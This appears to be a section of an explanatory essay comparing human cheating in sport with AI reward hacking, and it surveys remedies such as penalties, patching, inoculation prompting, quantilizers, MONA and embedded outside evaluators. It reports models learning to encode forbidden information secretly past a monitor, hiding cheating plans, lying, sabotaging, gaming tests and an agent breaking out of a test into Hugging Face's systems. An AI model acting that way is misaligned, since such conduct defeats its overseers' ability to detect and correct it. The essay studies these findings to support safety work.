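| Outside umpires | Someone with no stake in the result can punish them | Assessors who work inside AI companies |

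### Penalties

A ban can deter an athlete who has never served one, because the athlete can imagine losing a career. In reinforcement learning, a penalty lowers the model's reward after it tries something, and the update makes similar attempts less likely. This doesn't require the model to fear anything, and the model may have no career or reputation that a developer could threaten.

The difference is smaller for a reward-seeking model. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise to a supervisor when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, much as a player may follow the rules because the arbiter is watching. That restraint could fail if the model decided nobody was checking. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning went on, and that models' awareness of being tested has already affected some safety test results.

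Penalties can also teach concealment, because they apply only to exploits that the developer detects. Say an exploit earns G more reward than honest work if it goes unnoticed and F less if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. Its average advantage is

A = (1 − d)G − dF

As in the Price equation, training spreads a habit when A is positive and suppresses it when A is negative. Suppose G and F are both 1, and a model sometimes uses an exploit openly and sometimes in disguise. If the grader catches 90% of the open uses, A is −0.8 for them. If it catches 10% of the disguised uses, A is +0.8. Training then removes the open version and strengthens the disguised one, while the developer sees fewer exploits. The model doesn't have to plan this. Raising F to 10 would suppress the disguised version too, but no penalty affects an exploit the grader never catches.

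In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a simulated loan office. A language model rewrote each application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would turn out, so a monitor checked the model's notes for references to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality secretly and use it. In a separate experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without revealing the plan.

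Even a large fall in misconduct is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method that cut o3's rate of covert acts, such as lying and sabotage, from 13.0% to 0.4% in their tests. But Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the models often became more aware that they were in a test. The researchers also warned that some training practices could let misalignment "hide rather than vanish".

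Developers can keep some checks out of training, since training can't directly teach a model to evade a check that never affects the reward. But if they discard every model that fails such a check, they bring back some of the pressure to evade it.

### Closing channels

Developers usually deal with an exploit by removing the reward for it, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. Developers may correct a faulty test, make the checking program stricter or, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention, give an AI judge more detailed criteria. In the missing-file task, a checker that compared each summary with its article would have rejected the invented summary.

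The evidence for patching is mostly practical, since training stops reinforcing an exploit that no longer scores. But someone has to notice the exploit first. Farquhar and colleagues point out that agents can learn strategies that even experts do not understand, such as AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol. The reward in Go is exactly right, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward may be faulty, an overseer who can't understand a high-scoring strategy can't tell whether it is brilliant or an exploit.

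A patch is therefore narrower than a bridge screen, which blocks visual codes that nobody has invented yet. A closer equivalent is restricting what the agent can reach, for example by keeping the checking program on a machine that the agent can't read. This could block many exploits at once, but the barrier may have flaws of its own, as in the case of the agent that broke out of its cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. Some channels also have to stay open for the agent to do its job. For example, an agent that writes tests for its own code inevitably influences how easy those tests are.

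### Norms

A norm can restrain a competitor who is sure they won't be caught, so an equivalent for AI would be especially valuable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions reduced gaming in their tests, but developers have to know what to prohibit. Some newer training methods instead try to control what a model learns about itself when training rewards bad behaviour.

One counterpart, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that requests the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested it on a harmless habit. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the same examples. When they removed the instruction after training, the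 model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Without it, the model can fit the examples only by becoming one that speaks Spanish. The instruction lets the model fit them by doing as it is told, so training puts less pressure on its general behaviour to change.

They applied the same idea to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this effect in three settings, one of which used examples of reward hacking (also called specification gaming). A similar instruction that described writing code but did not mention errors did not reduce the effect.

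The inoculated models still had the narrow fault after the instruction was removed, so the method limited the damage from bad training examples without correcting the fault. Some later instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out the wider misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues trained their models on fixed examples, not through reinforcement learning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning. When they told a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but this no longer led to broader misconduct.

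This is an odd kind of norm because it permits the act. The nearest human equivalent is bluffing in poker. Someone who bluffs doesn't have to conclude that they are a liar, because deceiving opponents is part of the game. Naming sabotage in Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory contests discouraged some of it, whereas an inoculation prompt names the behaviour so that performing it implies less about the agent's character.

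Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to an ordinary norm. The developer asks the model for answers under an instruction that discourages the exploit, then trains it as though it had given those answers under an instruction that allowed the exploit. The model is therefore trained to behave well when misconduct appears to be allowed, a little like Gubby Allen refusing to bowl Bodyline. Azarbal and colleagues found that this reduced several learned habits, including writing code to fit faulty tests, lying to users and flattering them, even though the reward was still faulty.

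Human norms also depend on other people, who can boycott or shun a rival. Neither training method creates that kind of pressure. One advantage is that a group of agents can't enforce silence about cheating by threatening to shun an honest member that doesn't care what the others think.

### Lower stakes

Halving the prize spread halved sabotage in the three-worker model because the cost of sabotage stayed the same. Halving every reward would not change the behaviour of a system that simply picks the highest-scoring action, because the same action would still score highest, so researchers have looked for ways to limit the optimization itself. Smaller rewards would have an effect under some training methods, which also penalize a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

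#### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, an idea developed by Jessica Taylor, chooses at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that trusted people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random. By the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an action comfortably inside the top fraction has the probability

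P(action) / q

where P(action) is its probability in the base distribution. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is a harmful exploit that happens to score highest. An ordinary optimizer picks it every time, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of actions chooses it once in 1,000 times on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

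The protection weakens if exploits are common in the base distribution. If 30% of the cyclists in a race dope and every doped rider beats every clean one, a draw from the top 10% always picks a doped rider. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of using the exploit on each choice has a 63% chance of using it at least once in 1,000 independent choices.

The same cap applies to excellent actions. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times, so a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of human play would choose it at most once in 1,000. The cap reduces performance most where people rarely succeed, which is where a developer would most want a stronger system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too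 much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

#### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues instead limit how far ahead training rewards an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus whatever reward follows later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

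The overseer, a person or a model standing in for one, has to judge the step without seeing how it turned out. The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score rose, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote much better programs.

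Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose either kind of test earns 1 point for correctness, and the program written afterwards earns 1 point if the tests are easy or 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so easy tests win by 2 points to 1.6. Under MONA, the program's later score doesn't count towards the test-writing step, but the overseer's rating of the tests' usefulness does. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.2, thorough tests win by 1.9 to 1.2.

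MONA does not prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as flattering a user, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens that reason, although it does not show that MONA would have prevented the incident. The experiments were small, since the language models' tasks had two steps and only a simple grid world had longer sequences.

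Like a smaller prize spread, both methods reduce useful effort along with sabotage. In the test-writing experiment, however, MONA made the model more useful, because most of the score it gave up was misleading.

### Outside umpires

A referee is useful partly because players can't appoint or dismiss one during a match. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside assessors ongoing access like that of an employee. He compared the assessors to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

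Assessors want to work inside AI companies because many problems arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only the finished model also can't check whether the company's monitors cover every internal use.

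Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team such access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

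OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
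| Main limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm information from staff that Apollo can't establish independently | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part but does not pay them, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

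Critics told NPR that the scope was too narrow. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research was saying that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

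METR's work at Anthropic gives the first evidence of what assessors can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it publicly disagreed with its host about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed.

However, readers have little chance to check the reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that evidence was missing and describe it in general terms, whereas the bridge players who exposed cheats in 2015 published codes that anyone could test against the videos.

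Outside evaluators differ from referees most clearly in their lack of authority. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, and that the social ties between the two staffs would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR's published disagreement partly answers this objection by showing some independence of judgement, but METR has no equivalent of a referee's power to send a player off. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that assessments may achieve little if companies ignore them when making decisions.

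These assessors also mainly supervise the company, whereas a referee watches the players. Automated monitors that read an agent's actions and block some of them are closer to referees. METR plans to test such monitors as part of its work at OpenAI. A company that builds both the agent and the monitor resembles a national federation judging its own star athletes, so an outside check on the monitor is useful even if the assessor can't block anything.

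### Does the human comparison mislead?

One objection is that the comparison overstates the danger. Human rivalry involves evolved motives, such as anger and a desire for status. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, students paid to lower each other's rank even when no money depended on rank, and footballers fouled more just after losing the ball. A model that has never had to compete for food or a mate need not have these motives.

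That is a good reason not to expect spite from AI agents, but they don't need spite to exploit a task. The models Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited tasks without any opponents. Language models also learn from text written by people who felt rivalry, and nobody has established how much of that rivalry they pick up.

Models can also pick up bad behavior in ways that have no close human parallel. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas a model trained on popular tastes did not. We wouldn't expect a person's character to change that way, so human experience may be a poor guide to which lessons a model will apply in unrelated situations.

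The opposite objection is that the comparison understates the danger, because software can try far more options than a person can. If a trick turns up in one attempt in 10,000, a person who makes ten attempts has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a system that makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. Training can then reinforce the trick, and every copy of the trained model will have it. A human cheat has to teach each accomplice, and an accomplice may talk, as Shawn Eckardt did. Agents also don't get tired, risk their health or feel embarrassed when a supervisor checks their work.

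Developers also have some advantages that a chess arbiter lacks. They can run the same agent thousands of times, read much of its written reasoning and repair every copy they control at once. But the reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the agent is doing, and training against detected exploits can make it less accurate. Someone also has to find a fault before the developer can repair it.

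The two objections are compatible because the first concerns what an agent wants and the second concerns what it can do and discover, and acting outside the game depends on both. An agent with no wish to beat anyone could still find more ways around a task than the most determined human cheat.
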